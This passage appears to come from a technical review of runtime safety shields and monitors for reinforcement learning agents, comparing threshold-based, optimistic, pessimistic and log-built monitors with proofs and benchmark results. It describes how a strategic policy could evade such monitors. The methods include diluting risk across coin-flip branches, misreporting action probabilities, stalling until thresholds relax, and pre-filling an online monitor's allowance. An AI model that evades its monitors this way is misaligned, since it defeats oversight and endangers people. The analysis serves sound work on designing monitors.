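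Jansen and colleagues considered a more cautious rule that would prevent this kind of steering. It allows an action only if the risk would stay below a threshold even if the agent made the most dangerous choice at every later step. They decided against it because it can leave a state with no allowed action and may restrict the agent too much. For example, it would keep the drone on the ground, because the highest possible risk after take-off is 0.131. The rule would also need a fallback for states where it allows no action.

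### Too lax and too strict at once

Heck and colleagues prove that the δ-shield can be both too permissive and too strict, not just one or the other depending on the threshold. They define two guarantees weaker than soundness and full permissiveness. Weak safety requires that the choices executed so far in a run always match those of some policy within the allowance. The monitor can therefore permit a choice while the policy might still be within the allowance, but must block any choice that would rule out every such policy. Weak permissiveness lets the monitor interfere only if the policy's choices so far, including the one it now proposes, match those of some policy that exceeds the allowance.

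Their lemma is that, for every δ and every allowance ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which the δ-shield lacks weak safety and another in which it lacks weak permissiveness.

Both examples need only one decision. For the failure of weak safety, take ν = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, and let the safest action fail with probability 0.1 and another action with probability 0.14. Since 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.07 is less than 0.1, the monitor allows the riskier action. A policy that takes it has a total risk of 0.14, which exceeds ν. Memory would not help, because there are no earlier decisions to remember. The monitor's rule fails because it compares actions only with each other and does not use ν.

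To see how weak permissiveness fails, suppose one action has no risk and the other has a risk of exactly ν. No policy can exceed the allowance, so no monitor is needed. The δ-shield still blocks the riskier action, however small δ is, as it did with the drone at the depot.

The absolute rule has the same two faults, even with θ set equal to ν. In the three-state example, it allows both risky actions, even though no policy within the allowance could have made the same choices. It can also block actions needlessly. Suppose a run has a 5% chance of reaching a state where one action means certain disaster, and the agent has no other decisions to make. Even the worst policy is then within an allowance of 0.1. But the monitor blocks the action, because it applies the full threshold inside that state without accounting for how rarely a run gets there.

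### The designers' case

These rules take little computation to apply. The monitor stores the best-case risks in a table, and each check takes one lookup and one comparison. Because the rule for one state does not depend on the rule for another, Jansen and colleagues could compute the table piece by piece, leave out ghosts too far away to matter within ten steps, and spread the work over several processors. Removing everything irrelevant to safety reduced one of their Pac-Man mazes from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². The largest instance took around six hours on a single processor core. Jansen and colleagues also considered precomputed sets of permitted behaviour that do respect the overall limit. They judged that these would take too much computation, and since no single set contains all the others, a designer would have to deploy several.

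The monitors also protect a learning agent while it explores, as their designers intended. In the Pac-Man experiments, the agent loses 500 points when a ghost catches it and gains 500 for clearing the maze. On the smallest maze, with one ghost, it won 4% of its training games without the monitor and 84% with it. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver a package through wind that blew it off course 5% of the time, with a horizon of 20 steps. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with no monitor or with one that forbade all risk, because it could use a gap between two buildings while keeping a little further from the walls.

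An agent like this has no reason to move through a series of ever worse states, since it would lose a lot by crashing, so the designers can reasonably regard the steering examples as artificial for the agents they have in mind. This defence is weaker for repeated small risks. An agent that gains enough from each 1% gamble will keep gambling even if it has no wish to cause harm. Heck and colleagues' greedy agent, which merely ignored safety, exceeded the allowance under a threshold of this kind.

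Designers also value the ability to adjust the threshold during operation. Jansen and colleagues describe a scheme that lowers δ slightly whenever the agent stops making progress and restores it once progress resumes, which requires no new computation. Könighofer and colleagues suggest relaxing the threshold as the agent becomes more proficient. Both ideas suit a learner that gets stuck or improves honestly, but a strategic policy could stall on purpose until the monitor allows the action it wants, or behave well until the operator relaxes the threshold.

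## Running totals of the risk taken so far

A monitor that remembers past risks can stop an agent from repeating a small one indefinitely. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this memory is necessary, using a small predictable problem in which two histories lead to the same state, one with the risk budget intact and one with it spent. Exact accounting allows a risky action after the first history and forbids it after the second, but a rule based only on the current state and action must treat both the same way.

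Heck and colleagues propose two monitors that keep a running total of risk. Their optimistic shield adds up the avoidable risk the policy has taken, and their pessimistic shield adds up the risk the policy could have taken but didn't.

### The optimistic shield

The optimistic shield charges the policy for the amount by which a choice's best-case risk, Q_min, exceeds V_min in the same state. The safest action therefore costs nothing, even in a dangerous state. The shield multiplies each charge by the probability of the history up to that point and adds the results. Heck and colleagues call the total the incurred risk:

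$$\mathrm{irisk}(h,d)=\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,d_{k+1})-V_{\min}(s_k)\big)$$

Here h_k is the history up to step k, s_k is the state it ends in, and d_{k+1} is the choice the agent makes there. The last choice in the sum is d, the one the policy is now proposing. A choice can be a mixture of actions, in which case Q_min is the average over the mixture. The probability of a history depends on the environment's chance events and the policy's randomisation.

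The shield allows the proposal if the total, including the new charge, is at most ν − V_min(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Otherwise it restricts the policy to the safest actions, which add nothing to the total. The computation is cheap because the shield only has to store the total so far and the probability of the current history. (Despite the name, this is not the optimistic shield of Brorholt and colleagues, which assumes the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data.)

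This rule handles the examples where the thresholds failed. If the allowance is 0.1 and the agent can either stop safely or work with a 1% chance of disaster, the first round of work adds 0.01 to the total. The second adds 0.99 × 0.01, because the agent had to survive the first, and so on. After ten rounds the total is 0.096. An eleventh would bring it to 0.105, so the shield blocks that round.

In the row of states where the risk of stopping doubles at each step, the shield adds each rise in V_min to a running total. With an allowance of 0.1 and a starting risk of 0.01, that total can't exceed 0.09. Three moves bring it to 0.07 and a fourth would bring it to 0.15, so the agent has to stop when its risk is 0.08.

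The total is exact in both examples because only one history avoids disaster, so the charges along that history add up to all the avoidable risk in the policy. An exact total is harder to get in environments with several possible histories.

### Weak safety

In a finite MDP, if we add up the weighted charges over *every* history that a policy can produce, we get exactly the policy's risk minus V_min(s₀). A single run goes through only some of those histories. Since no charge is negative, the total from one run can understate the policy's avoidable risk but never overstate it:

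$$V_{\min}(s_0)+\mathrm{irisk}(h,d)\le \mathrm{risk}(\pi)$$

for any policy π that would produce the history h and then choose d. The optimistic shield intervenes only when the left-hand side exceeds ν, and by then the policy must have exceeded the allowance too. So the shield is fully permissive, and an operator can treat its first intervention as proof that the policy, left alone, would have been too risky.

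But a theorem by Heck and colleagues implies that the shield cannot also be sound in every environment. It is only weakly safe, meaning that the choices along any one history always match those of some policy within the allowance. One such policy makes the same choices along that history and acts as safely as possible if the run departs from it. Its risk is V_min(s₀) plus the incurred risk, and the shield keeps this sum at or below ν.

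Weak safety lets this harmless policy be a different one for each history, but soundness requires the *same* policy to be within the allowance on all histories together. In the two-branch game, the shield counts the risky action on the left as a risk of 0.5, as if the policy would have been safe on the right, and does the reverse on the right. It therefore allows both risky actions, and a policy that takes the risky action on whichever branch it reaches is certain to end in disaster.

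Heck and colleagues' theorem is correct that the optimistic shield is only weakly safe. However, their paper's conclusion lists the shield among the monitors that guarantee safety, and their table of results labels it unsafe.

This shield doesn't protect the drone much either. Suppose the drone leaves the depot and takes the short route whenever it flies. Leaving adds about 0.010 to the running total, the first short route adds 0.056 if the air is gusty, and a second one in gusts adds another 0.008. The total on any possible day is therefore at most about 0.073, well within the allowance of 0.1. The shield never intervenes, although the policy's risk is 0.131.

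### Diluting the risk

The risk the shield records can differ from the risk the policy takes by much more than this. The failures below follow from the definition of incurred risk, but Heck and colleagues do not state them.

Suppose a run randomly enters one of m equally likely branches, and each branch offers a safe action and an action that makes disaster certain. The dangerous action has an excess risk of 1, but the shield multiplies this by the history's probability, 1/m, and so adds only 1/m to the running total. With an allowance of ν = 0.01 and m = 100, it adds exactly 0.01 in each branch and allows the dangerous action in all of them. A policy that always takes that action causes disaster with probability 1, a hundred times the allowance.

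Having fewer branches reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. With 50 branches, the shield would block certain disaster in a branch, which adds 0.02 to the risk, but it would allow a policy to take the dangerous action half the time. A policy that proposes this in every branch has a risk of 0.5. With m branches, the worst policy in this kind of game can reach a risk of mν or 1, whichever is smaller.

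Rules for ignoring small risks raise a similar problem in ethics. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that such a rule either recommends ignoring things nobody should ignore, such as the sure death of a person, or is unusable for ordinary decision makers. The optimistic shield adds up small risks along a run rather than ignoring them, but it never adds them up across branches, even though small risks in different branches can add up to a sure disaster.

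The policy can also create the branches itself. Suppose nothing in the environment is random and the agent has two equivalent, harmless actions, such as turning a camera left or right. The policy chooses between them by a fair coin flip, seven times. The shield counts no risk for these choices because both actions are as safe as possible. Each of the 128 resulting histories has probability 1/128, or about 0.0078. If the policy then proposes an action certain to cause disaster, the shield counts the risk as 0.0078 and permits the action under a 1% allowance. The policy can do the same after every sequence of flips, which makes disaster certain.

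Tightening the allowance hardly helps. An allowance of one in a million requires 20 flips instead of seven, because each extra flip halves the risk added to the running total.

A policy that cannot randomize its actions can often escape the optimistic shield by waiting. At any point in a run, the remaining charges can't add up to more than the probability of the history so far. Once that probability is no larger than the unspent budget, the shield will never intervene again. In the drone's weather, even the most likely sequence, calm air every time, has a probability below 1% after 21 flights. A drone that flew safely until then and had an unspent budget of 1% could do anything afterwards. Since almost any detailed history of a long run in a random environment is improbable, the shield tends to stop constraining the policy as the run goes on.

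The operator could stop the policy from exploiting coin flips by requiring it to name a single action each time and leaving its randomisation out of the history's probability. The monitor would then no longer be fully permissive for policies that randomise. The restriction also doesn't address branches that the environment creates.

### Charging the full amount

A more thorough repair is to drop the weighting by history. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen et al., 2026) analyses a ledger of this kind for AI agents that use software tools. Before the agent executes an action directly, the ledger adds an estimate of the action's expected harm, given everything that has happened so far. It blocks direct execution if the total would exceed a budget. *CASEL* proves that if each entry is at least as large as the true expected harm, and the entries in any run never add up to more than the budget, then the expected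 total harm from directly executed actions stays within the budget. The proof averages over runs and makes no assumptions about the policy's intentions.

The same argument gives a sound version of the incurred-risk rule. This version adds the full excess of Q_min over V_min for each action to a running total, and lets no run's total exceed ν − V_min(s₀). A policy's risk equals V_min(s₀) plus its average total, so the risk cannot exceed ν. The seven coin flips don't help the policy here, because the disaster that follows them adds 1 to the total instead of 1/128.

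This version also works for the drone. It allows the short route in calm air on both flights and blocks it in gusts, where the charge would be about 0.28. With ten parcels, it allows at most six short flights, whereas under the absolute threshold the drone could exceed its allowance by taking the short route whenever the air was calm.

The drawback is that the monitor counts an action's full risk even in situations that rarely arise. In the earlier example, a run reaches the dangerous state only 5% of the time, but the disastrous action would still add 1 to the running total. The monitor therefore blocks the action, although even the worst policy's overall risk is within the allowance.

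Zhang and colleagues also simulated agents taking 20 actions per run and compared ways of choosing which actions to check, using the same amount of computation. Adding the ledger raised the share of runs with a serious harmful side effect from 7.0% to 11.8%. A full ledger triggered extra checks even for low-risk actions late in the run, which left less computation for checking riskier ones. This result doesn't contradict the proof, because the simulated agents weren't strategic and the ledger's entries were estimates that could be too low. But it suggests that a budget for the whole run can be a poor way to allocate limited checking.

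Other recent monitors also track a remaining budget. The monitor in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is looser early in a run and tightens as the agent uses up its budget. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* passes a budget from state to state, but requires only that the average budget over the possible next states, under the least favourable transition probabilities, stay within the current budget. An unlikely state adds little to this average and can therefore receive a large budget, so this monitor does allow more risk in rare situations.

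### The pessimistic shield

Heck and colleagues' other monitor keeps the weighting by history but counts something else. Write Q_max for the risk of a choice if the agent acts as dangerously as possible afterwards. If V_max in the same state is larger than this, the policy has given up an opportunity to cause harm. The incurred safety adds up what the policy has given up:

$$\mathrm{isafety}(h,d)=\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h_k)\,\big(V_{\max}(s_k)-Q_{\max}(s_k,d_{k+1})\big)$$

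The pessimistic shield allows a proposal only if this total, including the proposal's own contribution, is at least V_max(s₀) − ν. Until a proposal meets this condition, the shield restricts the policy to the safest actions.

The incurred safety gives an upper bound on the policy's risk, just as the incurred risk gives a lower one:

$$V_{\min}(s_0)+\mathrm{irisk}(h,d)\le\mathrm{risk}(\pi)\le V_{\max}(s_0)-\mathrm{isafety}(h,d)$$

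The optimistic shield allows a choice as long as the lower bound is at most ν, whereas the pessimistic shield blocks it until the upper bound is at most ν.

Monitoring is therefore sound, meaning the resulting policy has risk at most ν. If the total reaches the required level in at least one history this policy can produce, the upper bound applies, so the risk is at most ν. This holds whatever the policy does in other histories, because the bound already covers the worst case there. If the total never reaches the required level, the shield has restricted the policy to the safest actions throughout, so its risk is V_min(s₀), which is also at most ν.

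The shield is only weakly permissive, meaning it interferes only when some policy that exceeds the allowance would have made the same choices so far. One such policy makes the observed choices and then the most dangerous ones everywhere else. If V_max(s₀) is already within the allowance, no policy can exceed it, so the shield allows everything. This covers the rare dangerous state in the example above, where counting the risk in full was too strict.

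In the two-branch game, the assumption about unobserved branches makes the shield much stricter than necessary. V_max is 1 and ν is 0.5, so the policy must show that it has given up at least 0.5. On either branch, the risky action gives up nothing, and even a mixture with a small chance of the risky action falls short. The shield therefore blocks the risky action on both branches, although a sound monitor could allow it on one of them.

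The order of choices also matters. In Heck and colleagues' three-state example, the allowance of 0.2 covers one risky action but not two. The two shields behave as follows.

| First choice | Second choice | Policy's risk | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0.100 | allows both | allows both |
| safe | risky | 0.190 | allows both | allows both |
| risky | safe | 0.190 | allows both | blocks the first |
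| risky | risky | 0.271 | blocks the second | blocks the first |

The two middle policies are equally risky, but the pessimistic shield accepts only the one that starts with the safe action. Choosing that action first gives up 0.081, more than the required 0.071. Starting with the risky action gives up nothing, and the shield doesn't count what the policy would do later. Heck and colleagues also consider a policy that mixes the two actions equally in the first state. Its risk is between 0.145 and 0.2305, depending on the second choice, so the optimistic shield allows the mixture and the pessimistic shield blocks it.

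This shield keeps even the most careful drone pilot on the ground, because leaving the depot does not reduce the worst-case risk. The drone could still take the most dangerous route on every flight. But suppose the policy proposes to leave with probability 0.76 and otherwise stay in the depot. The chance of staying reduces the worst-case risk enough that the shield allows the proposal and, if the drone leaves, never intervenes again that day. The drone can then take the short route in every gust. Its overall risk is 0.76 × 0.131, just under 0.1, so the guarantee holds. An operator could reasonably reject a monitor that allows this policy, which uses almost the entire allowance, but grounds a careful pilot whose risk would be below 0.01. Heck and colleagues found the pessimistic shield overly conservative on their benchmarks.

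### Drawing the action

The drone's lottery protects people only if the drone really stays in the depot 24% of the time. A policy that announced the lottery but always left would have a risk of 0.131, even though the monitor has been proved sound. The proof covers only policies that act with the probabilities they state. Both shields use those stated probabilities in their calculations, and a single run can't show whether the policy followed them.

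The optimistic shield is even easier to exploit. A policy can state that it will take a disastrous action with probability 0.01, add at most 0.01 to the running total, and then take the action for certain. Counting the risk in full doesn't prevent this, because the amount counted would still depend on the stated probability. A trusted component therefore has to draw the action from the distribution that the policy submits, and it has to do so after the submission, using randomness that the policy can't predict. Otherwise the policy could set its stated probabilities so that the draw selects an action of its choice.

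In conventional reinforcement learning, the agent's software normally outputs probabilities and a separate routine draws the action, so this is easy to arrange. Language models acting as agents often have to draw the action themselves, and they are bad at it even when they have no reason to cheat. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked three Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not exploit the pattern. With perfect randomisation, an attacker would succeed 75% of the time. The models almost never inspected certain servers, so an attacker who had observed their past choices would have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time.

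The problem affects more than one family of models. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions, with a separate request for each of 1,000 draws. Ten of the models failed on every distribution. Models can be especially inaccurate with small probabilities, which matter most to a monitor with a small allowance. In *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026), a small language model told to flip a coin with a 0.005 chance of heads gave heads a probability of 0.678. Training reduced this to 0.041, which is still about eight times too high. If heads meant disaster, a monitor that relied on the stated 0.005 would, before training, count less than 1% of the model's real risk.

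Most language models already have an external sampler, but it draws the next piece of text, not the next action. As Gu and colleagues point out, two different actions can begin with the same piece of text, and a model may have settled on an action in its written reasoning before it states its answer. The trusted component therefore needs an explicit list of actions and probabilities from the model. The model can still choose those probabilities strategically, so trusted sampling does not repair the optimistic shield, and the seven coin flips work just as well when they are fair.

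Another option is to check the draws afterwards. *DiFR* (2025) presents a way to check whether a provider has run a language model correctly, by comparing the output with that of a trusted copy using the same random seed. Fixing the seed leaves little room for the outputs to differ, so the comparison reveals sampling errors. A safety monitor would need a trusted copy of the policy and would have to finish the check before the action takes effect. If the policy can submit its probabilities as a list, drawing the action from that list is much simpler.

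## Reserving the allowance for chosen histories

The pessimistic shield permits the risky action in neither branch of the two-branch game, although a sound monitor can permit it in one. Heck and colleagues therefore also study sound monitors that use more of the allowance. These monitors fix in advance which histories may carry risk and allow only the safest actions in all others.

### Saturated monitors

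A sound monitor is saturated if it could not allow any further policy without becoming unsound. That is, no sound monitor allows everything the saturated monitor allows and also a policy that the saturated monitor overrides.

The two-branch game has a whole family of saturated monitors, one for each number p between 0 and 1. On the left, the monitor accepts a choice if it gives the risky action a probability of at most p. On the right, the limit is 1 − p. The worst policy uses both limits in full, for a risk of (p + 1 − p)/2 = 0.5, which is exactly the allowance. Raising either limit would therefore make the monitor unsound. (The formula that Heck and colleagues print for the right-hand branch limits the safe action instead of the risky one. This must be a misprint, because the monitor would then accept a policy that always takes the risky action on the right, and it would be unsound for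 every p above 0.)

These monitors permit very different policies. With p = 0.5, the monitor accepts half of the acceptable mixtures, the most any sound monitor can accept here, but it overrides every policy that is sure to take the risky action on either side. With p = 1, it accepts two of the three acceptable deterministic policies and almost none of the mixtures. Both monitors are saturated, so a designer cannot choose between them by saturation alone.

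Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated monitor exists for every MDP and every allowance. In the main step, they combine a chain of sound monitors, each at least as permissive as the one before, into a monitor that allows whatever any of them allows. If this combined monitor allowed a policy with a risk above ν, the policy's risk would already exceed ν within some finite number of steps, and the policy makes only finitely many choices in that time. Some monitor in the chain would allow all of those choices and so be unsound, which contradicts the assumption that every monitor in the chain is sound. The rest of the proof uses the axiom of choice, so it gives no procedure for finding a saturated monitor. In an MDP where no run can return to an earlier state, the number of histories is finite and a linear-programming solver can find a saturated monitor.

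A saturated monitor that allows two choices after some history also allows every mixture of them. A policy that mixes them has a risk between the risks of the two policies that each pick only one, so allowing the mixture can't raise the worst-case risk.

The optimistic and pessimistic shields bound this family. The optimistic shield allows exactly the choices that at least one saturated monitor allows, and the pessimistic shield allows only choices that all of them allow. Heck and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the pessimistic shield allows every such choice.

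### Building a monitor from a log

Heck and colleagues build a usable monitor from a log of histories and the choices an agent proposed after them. Their method starts with a monitor that allows only the safest actions, which is the zero-allowance monitor whenever zero risk is achievable. It then goes through the log one entry at a time, adding permission for the logged choice after that history and for the earlier choices needed to reach that history. It keeps each addition only if the enlarged monitor is still sound.

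The soundness check applies the earlier worst-case recursion over histories to the enlarged monitor M. For a history h ending in state s, let J(h) be the set of choices that M has listed after h. The value of the monitor is then

$$V_M(h)=\max\Big(\{V_{\min}(s)\}\cup\{Q_M(h,d): d\in J(h)\}\Big)$$

$$Q_M(h,d)=\sum_{a}d(a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_M(h\,d\,a\,s')$$

The second line averages over the actions in the choice d and the states they can lead to. M is sound if and only if its value at the start is at most ν.

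In the two-branch game, suppose the log contains the risky action on the left, then the risky action on the right. Adding the first gives a value of 0.5, so the method keeps it. Adding the second would give a value of 1, so the method discards it.

Consider the drone with two parcels and an allowance of 0.1. Suppose its log begins with proposals from a policy whose goal is a collision and continues with proposals from the reward-seeking policy, which takes the short route only in calm air.

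| Proposed addition | Worst-case risk with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the depot | 0.010 | keep |
| Short route in gusts on the first flight | 0.065 | keep |
| Short route in gusts again on the second flight | 0.073 | keep |
| Short route in gusts on the second flight, after a calm first flight by the long route | 0.118 | discard |
| Short route in calm air on the first flight | 0.080 | keep |
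| Short route in calm air again on the second flight | 0.086 | keep |

The second and fourth entries would each be acceptable alone. They apply under different weather on the first flight, so no single day contains both, and a monitor that added up risk only along the current day could not detect the conflict. The conflict shows up in the value equation because the equation covers all the listed histories together.

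Heck and colleagues prove that the finished monitor agrees with some saturated monitor on every entry in the log. This saturated monitor extends the finished one, so it allows everything the method kept. It cannot allow anything the method discarded, because each discarded entry would have made even the smaller monitor unsound. For histories outside the log, the finished monitor falls back on the safest actions, so it can be much stricter than any saturated monitor until the log is long enough.

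The order of the log can affect which actions the monitor allows. If the risky action on the right comes first in the two-branch game, the monitor reserves the allowance for the right. In the drone example, an allowance of 0.1 is enough for all of the reward-seeking policy's proposals even when the other policy's proposals come first, but an allowance of 0.07 is not. If the short route in first-flight gusts comes first, it brings the worst-case risk to 0.065. Adding the short route on a calm first flight would raise that to 0.073, so the reward-seeking policy has to take the long route when the first flight is calm, although its own risk is only 0.024. If the reward-seeking policy's proposals come first, the method keeps all of them and discards the short route in first-flight gusts.

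### Updating between episodes

The log can also be built while the agent works. Heck and colleagues describe an online version that divides the agent's work into episodes, such as days for the drone. The first episode runs under the monitor that allows only the safest actions. After each episode, the method reviews the agent's proposed choices, including those the monitor blocked, and adds the ones that fit within the allowance to those the monitor permits. The updated monitor is used for the next episode.

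On the first day, the policy proposes to leave the depot, and the monitor keeps the drone there. On the second day, the monitor lets the drone leave but replaces a proposed short route with the long one. If the same weather occurs on the third day, the monitor may allow the short route. The monitor thus blocks each new choice at least once, even when its risk would fit easily within the allowance.

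This version is sound in every episode because one fixed, sound monitor governs the whole episode. A sound monitor keeps every policy within the allowance, even if the policy influenced the monitor through its earlier proposals or changes its behaviour from one episode to the next.

Heck and colleagues prove that the monitor can be unsound if it runs the soundness check as soon as the policy proposes a choice and allows the choice at once if it passes. Checking this early would avoid blocking a choice that the monitor is about to accept anyway. The two-branch game again provides an example of the unsoundness, with a monitor that starts with only the safest actions listed.

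1. If the coin sends the run left, the policy proposes the risky action. Adding it gives a worst-case risk of 0.5, so the monitor allows it.
2. If the coin sends the run right, the policy again proposes the risky action. The monitor has no entry for the left branch, because this run never went there. Adding the risky action on the right also gives 0.5, so the monitor allows it too.

Disaster is certain even though the monitor in force is sound in both cases. This can happen because the coin determines which monitor is in force. When the update happens between episodes, the allowance belongs to one branch before the coin lands, and the policy cannot move it to the other.

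### What early proposals can gain

A strategic policy can use the online version to reserve the allowance for disastrous actions. It loses nothing by proposing them, because the monitor blocks new proposals but still records them. The policy can propose the most dangerous actions in the first few episodes and fill the monitor's list with them before anyone proposes anything useful. After that, it may be able to use the whole allowance in every episode, while an ordinary agent would probably use much less.

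It cannot get more than the allowance. The two tricks that worked best against other monitors fail here:

- *Spreading the risk over many histories.* Suppose the allowance is 0.01 and the policy flips a coin seven times before proposing certain disaster, as it could against the optimistic shield. The first sequence of flips in the log brings the worst-case risk to 1/128, or about 0.008. A second sequence would bring it to 0.016. The monitor therefore permits the disaster after one of the 128 sequences and blocks it after the others. (A trusted component still has to draw the actions, since the recursion relies on the probabilities that the policy states.)
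- *Earning trust.* A good record gains the policy nothing, because the constructed monitor grows only when the worst-case calculation permits it.

A policy that fills the list can still do harm by crowding out useful behaviour. With the allowance of 0.07, a policy that proposed the short route in gusts first would leave the drone slower on calm days for as long as the operator kept the monitor. This matters most if several agents share a monitor, or if a later, better version of the agent inherits it.

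Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the early proposals through another monitor so that less useful choices don't take up space. For the drone, the absolute threshold of 0.1 would work well as a filter, since it blocks the short route in gusts and admits everything the reward-seeking policy proposes. A threshold that is unsound by itself can therefore help decide which risks to include, while the value equation keeps the total within the allowance.

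The guarantee also applies to each episode separately. A policy that uses its full daily allowance of 0.1 has a 65% chance of causing at least one collision in ten days. An operator who cares about the whole ten days should treat them as one episode or set a smaller daily allowance.

### Monitors without memory

A list of histories can grow long, and a permission for one history doesn't apply to another that ends in the same state. Heck and colleagues therefore also construct memoryless monitors, which list choices for each state instead. One entry in the log then applies to every run that reaches that state, so the monitor needs less data and less storage. Because runs can revisit states, checking soundness now requires solving for the worst case over the whole MDP.

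The drawback is that a memoryless monitor must treat the first visit to a state the same as the five-hundredth. In the earlier example of the agent that can stop or work, a monitor that records histories can permit ten rounds of work under an allowance of 0.1. A memoryless monitor that permitted work once would permit it forever, making disaster almost certain, so it can't let the agent work with probability 1 even once. As a compromise, Heck and colleagues sketch monitors that remember a fixed number of recent steps.

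Memoryless monitors closely resemble permissive controllers, which engineers have studied for longer. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) models a system as a stochastic game between a controller and its environment. A permissive controller gives a set of permitted actions in each state. It is sound if the requirement holds however one chooses among these actions and whatever the environment does. The designer assigns a penalty to each blocked action, and the aim is to find a sound controller with the smallest total penalty. The total can simply add up the penalties, or it can weight each one by how likely the system is to reach a state where the block matters.

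Finding such a controller is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the model. Dräger and colleagues prove this by showing that it is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. A version of the two-branch game with many corridors shows the connection. Each corridor has some probability and contains an action that leads to certain disaster. Permitting that action uses up risk equal to the corridor's probability and has some value to the operator. Choosing the most valuable set of permissions within the allowance is then a knapsack problem.

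The method of Heck and colleagues avoids this difficulty because it takes permissions in the order of the log and keeps each one that fits, rather than searching for the best set. The resulting set may be much less useful than the best one that would fit. The advantage is that the log contains behaviour an agent actually proposed, whereas a penalty score might favour permissions that no one would ever use.

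Dräger and colleagues also let the controller choose its set of permitted actions at random. This can reduce the penalty further, but an optimal controller may then not exist. In one of their examples, the agent can wait or move on, and it must eventually move on. The controller can ensure this by blocking waiting with any positive probability at each step. Halving that probability always lowers the penalty, but a controller that never blocks waiting fails the requirement.

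Solvers can often handle the problem in practice, despite its worst-case difficulty. Dräger and colleagues turn it into a mixed-integer linear program, with one yes-or-no variable for each action in each state. On six case studies, with up to about 97,000 states, the faster of their two solvers took between half a second and three and a half minutes to find an optimal controller with fixed sets of permitted actions. The solver also produces sound controllers along the way, so an engineer can stop early and accept a stricter one. In one case study, a selfish household in a local electricity network gains by ignoring a protocol that spreads demand over the day. The controller limits the probability that the household deviates from the protocol, whatever the household prefers. Tightening that limit from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the penalty from 52 to 186.

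*Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) extends the approach to models that give only a range for each transition probability. Its controller permits as many actions as possible while meeting the requirement for every probability in those ranges. In tests, it kept between 67% and nearly 100% of the actions in states that offered a choice. Running time depended more on a model's structure than on its size. A grid with 113,036 states took about 3 seconds, while a vehicle model with 567 states took 43 minutes.

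Their score is a count, and several controllers can tie for the highest count. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, aim instead for a "maximally permissive" set of safe policies by removing unsafe actions from a similar model. In an environment like the two-branch game, no sound monitor allows every safe policy, so such a set can be maximal only in the sense that no other policy can be added without making the monitor unsound.

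*Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) gives the designer the same freedom. Its method assigns a number to each state and permits an action if this number does not rise on average when the agent takes it. Many assignments can satisfy the same overall threshold, and the designer can look for one that permits more. Assigning 1 to every state permits every action, but provides no guarantee. In the two-branch game, a designer could assign p to the left branch and 1 − p to the right, which divides the allowance as the saturated monitors do.

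### How the monitors performed

Heck and colleagues tested their monitors on a corridor with slippery cells, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery grids. The models have between 15 and about 87,000 states. Each monitor supervised the greedy, timid and random agents at three allowances: 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in the corridor, and 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 elsewhere. For each of the 36 combinations of environment, agent and allowance, they report the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 50 steps and the share of the agent's choices that the monitor allowed.

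Most of these figures are exact, but those for the online monitor and the optimistic shield are estimates from three simulations of a million steps each. The offline monitor, which starts from an existing log, was built from a million steps by the agent it then supervised. Its results therefore show how it performs with an agent it was made for, and it would probably restrict a different agent more.

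The table gives the results for the greedy agent with an allowance of 0.2. Each cell shows the risk, then the share of choices allowed. The additive threshold is a variant of the δ-shield.

| Environment | No monitor | Zero allowance | Additive threshold | Offline | Online | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor (15 states) | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0.125; 74% | 0.125; 97% | 0.125; 94% | 0.125; 74% |
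| Power management (797) | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.097; 91% | 0.062; 87% | 0.155; 92% |
| Smaller drone grid (1,859) | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 66% | 0.160; 54% | 0.054; 24% |
| Larger drone grid (about 87,000) | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.200; 74% | 0.197; 73% | 0; 16% |

The larger drone grid shows the benefit most clearly. Without a monitor, the greedy agent almost always crashed. The zero-allowance monitor prevented every crash but allowed only 16% of the agent's choices, while the offline monitor allowed 74% and kept the risk at the allowance. The additive threshold did better in this case, allowing 92% of choices at a lower risk, but an operator could not have relied on that because it let the risk exceed the allowance in 12 of the 36 combinations. In power management, it left the greedy agent's risk at 0.479 when the allowance was 0.01. The offline monitor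 held that risk to 0.010 and allowed 79% of choices.

The optimistic shield failed badly with the random agent. In the larger drone grid, that agent reached an unsafe state with probability 0.785 under an allowance of 0.01, and the shield permitted nearly all of its choices. The pessimistic shield behaved almost exactly like the zero-allowance monitor throughout.

The constructed monitors gained much less when the allowance was small. In the smaller drone grid with an allowance of 0.01, the offline monitor allowed 22% of the greedy agent's choices, compared with 21% for the zero-allowance monitor. In the same grid, the constructed monitors allowed 72% of the random agent's choices at every allowance, the same as the zero-allowance monitor. This is probably because a random agent rarely repeats a long history, so a permission for one run seldom applies to the next. A memoryless monitor doesn't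 have this problem, and it allowed 81% of the random agent's choices at an allowance of 0.2. In power management, the memoryless monitor allowed all the choices of the timid and random agents at that allowance.

The constructed monitors sometimes interfered with an agent that needed no restriction. The timid agent in the smaller drone grid had a risk of only 0.014 without a monitor. With an allowance of 0.2, the offline monitor still blocked about 15% of its choices, and the memoryless one blocked 36%.

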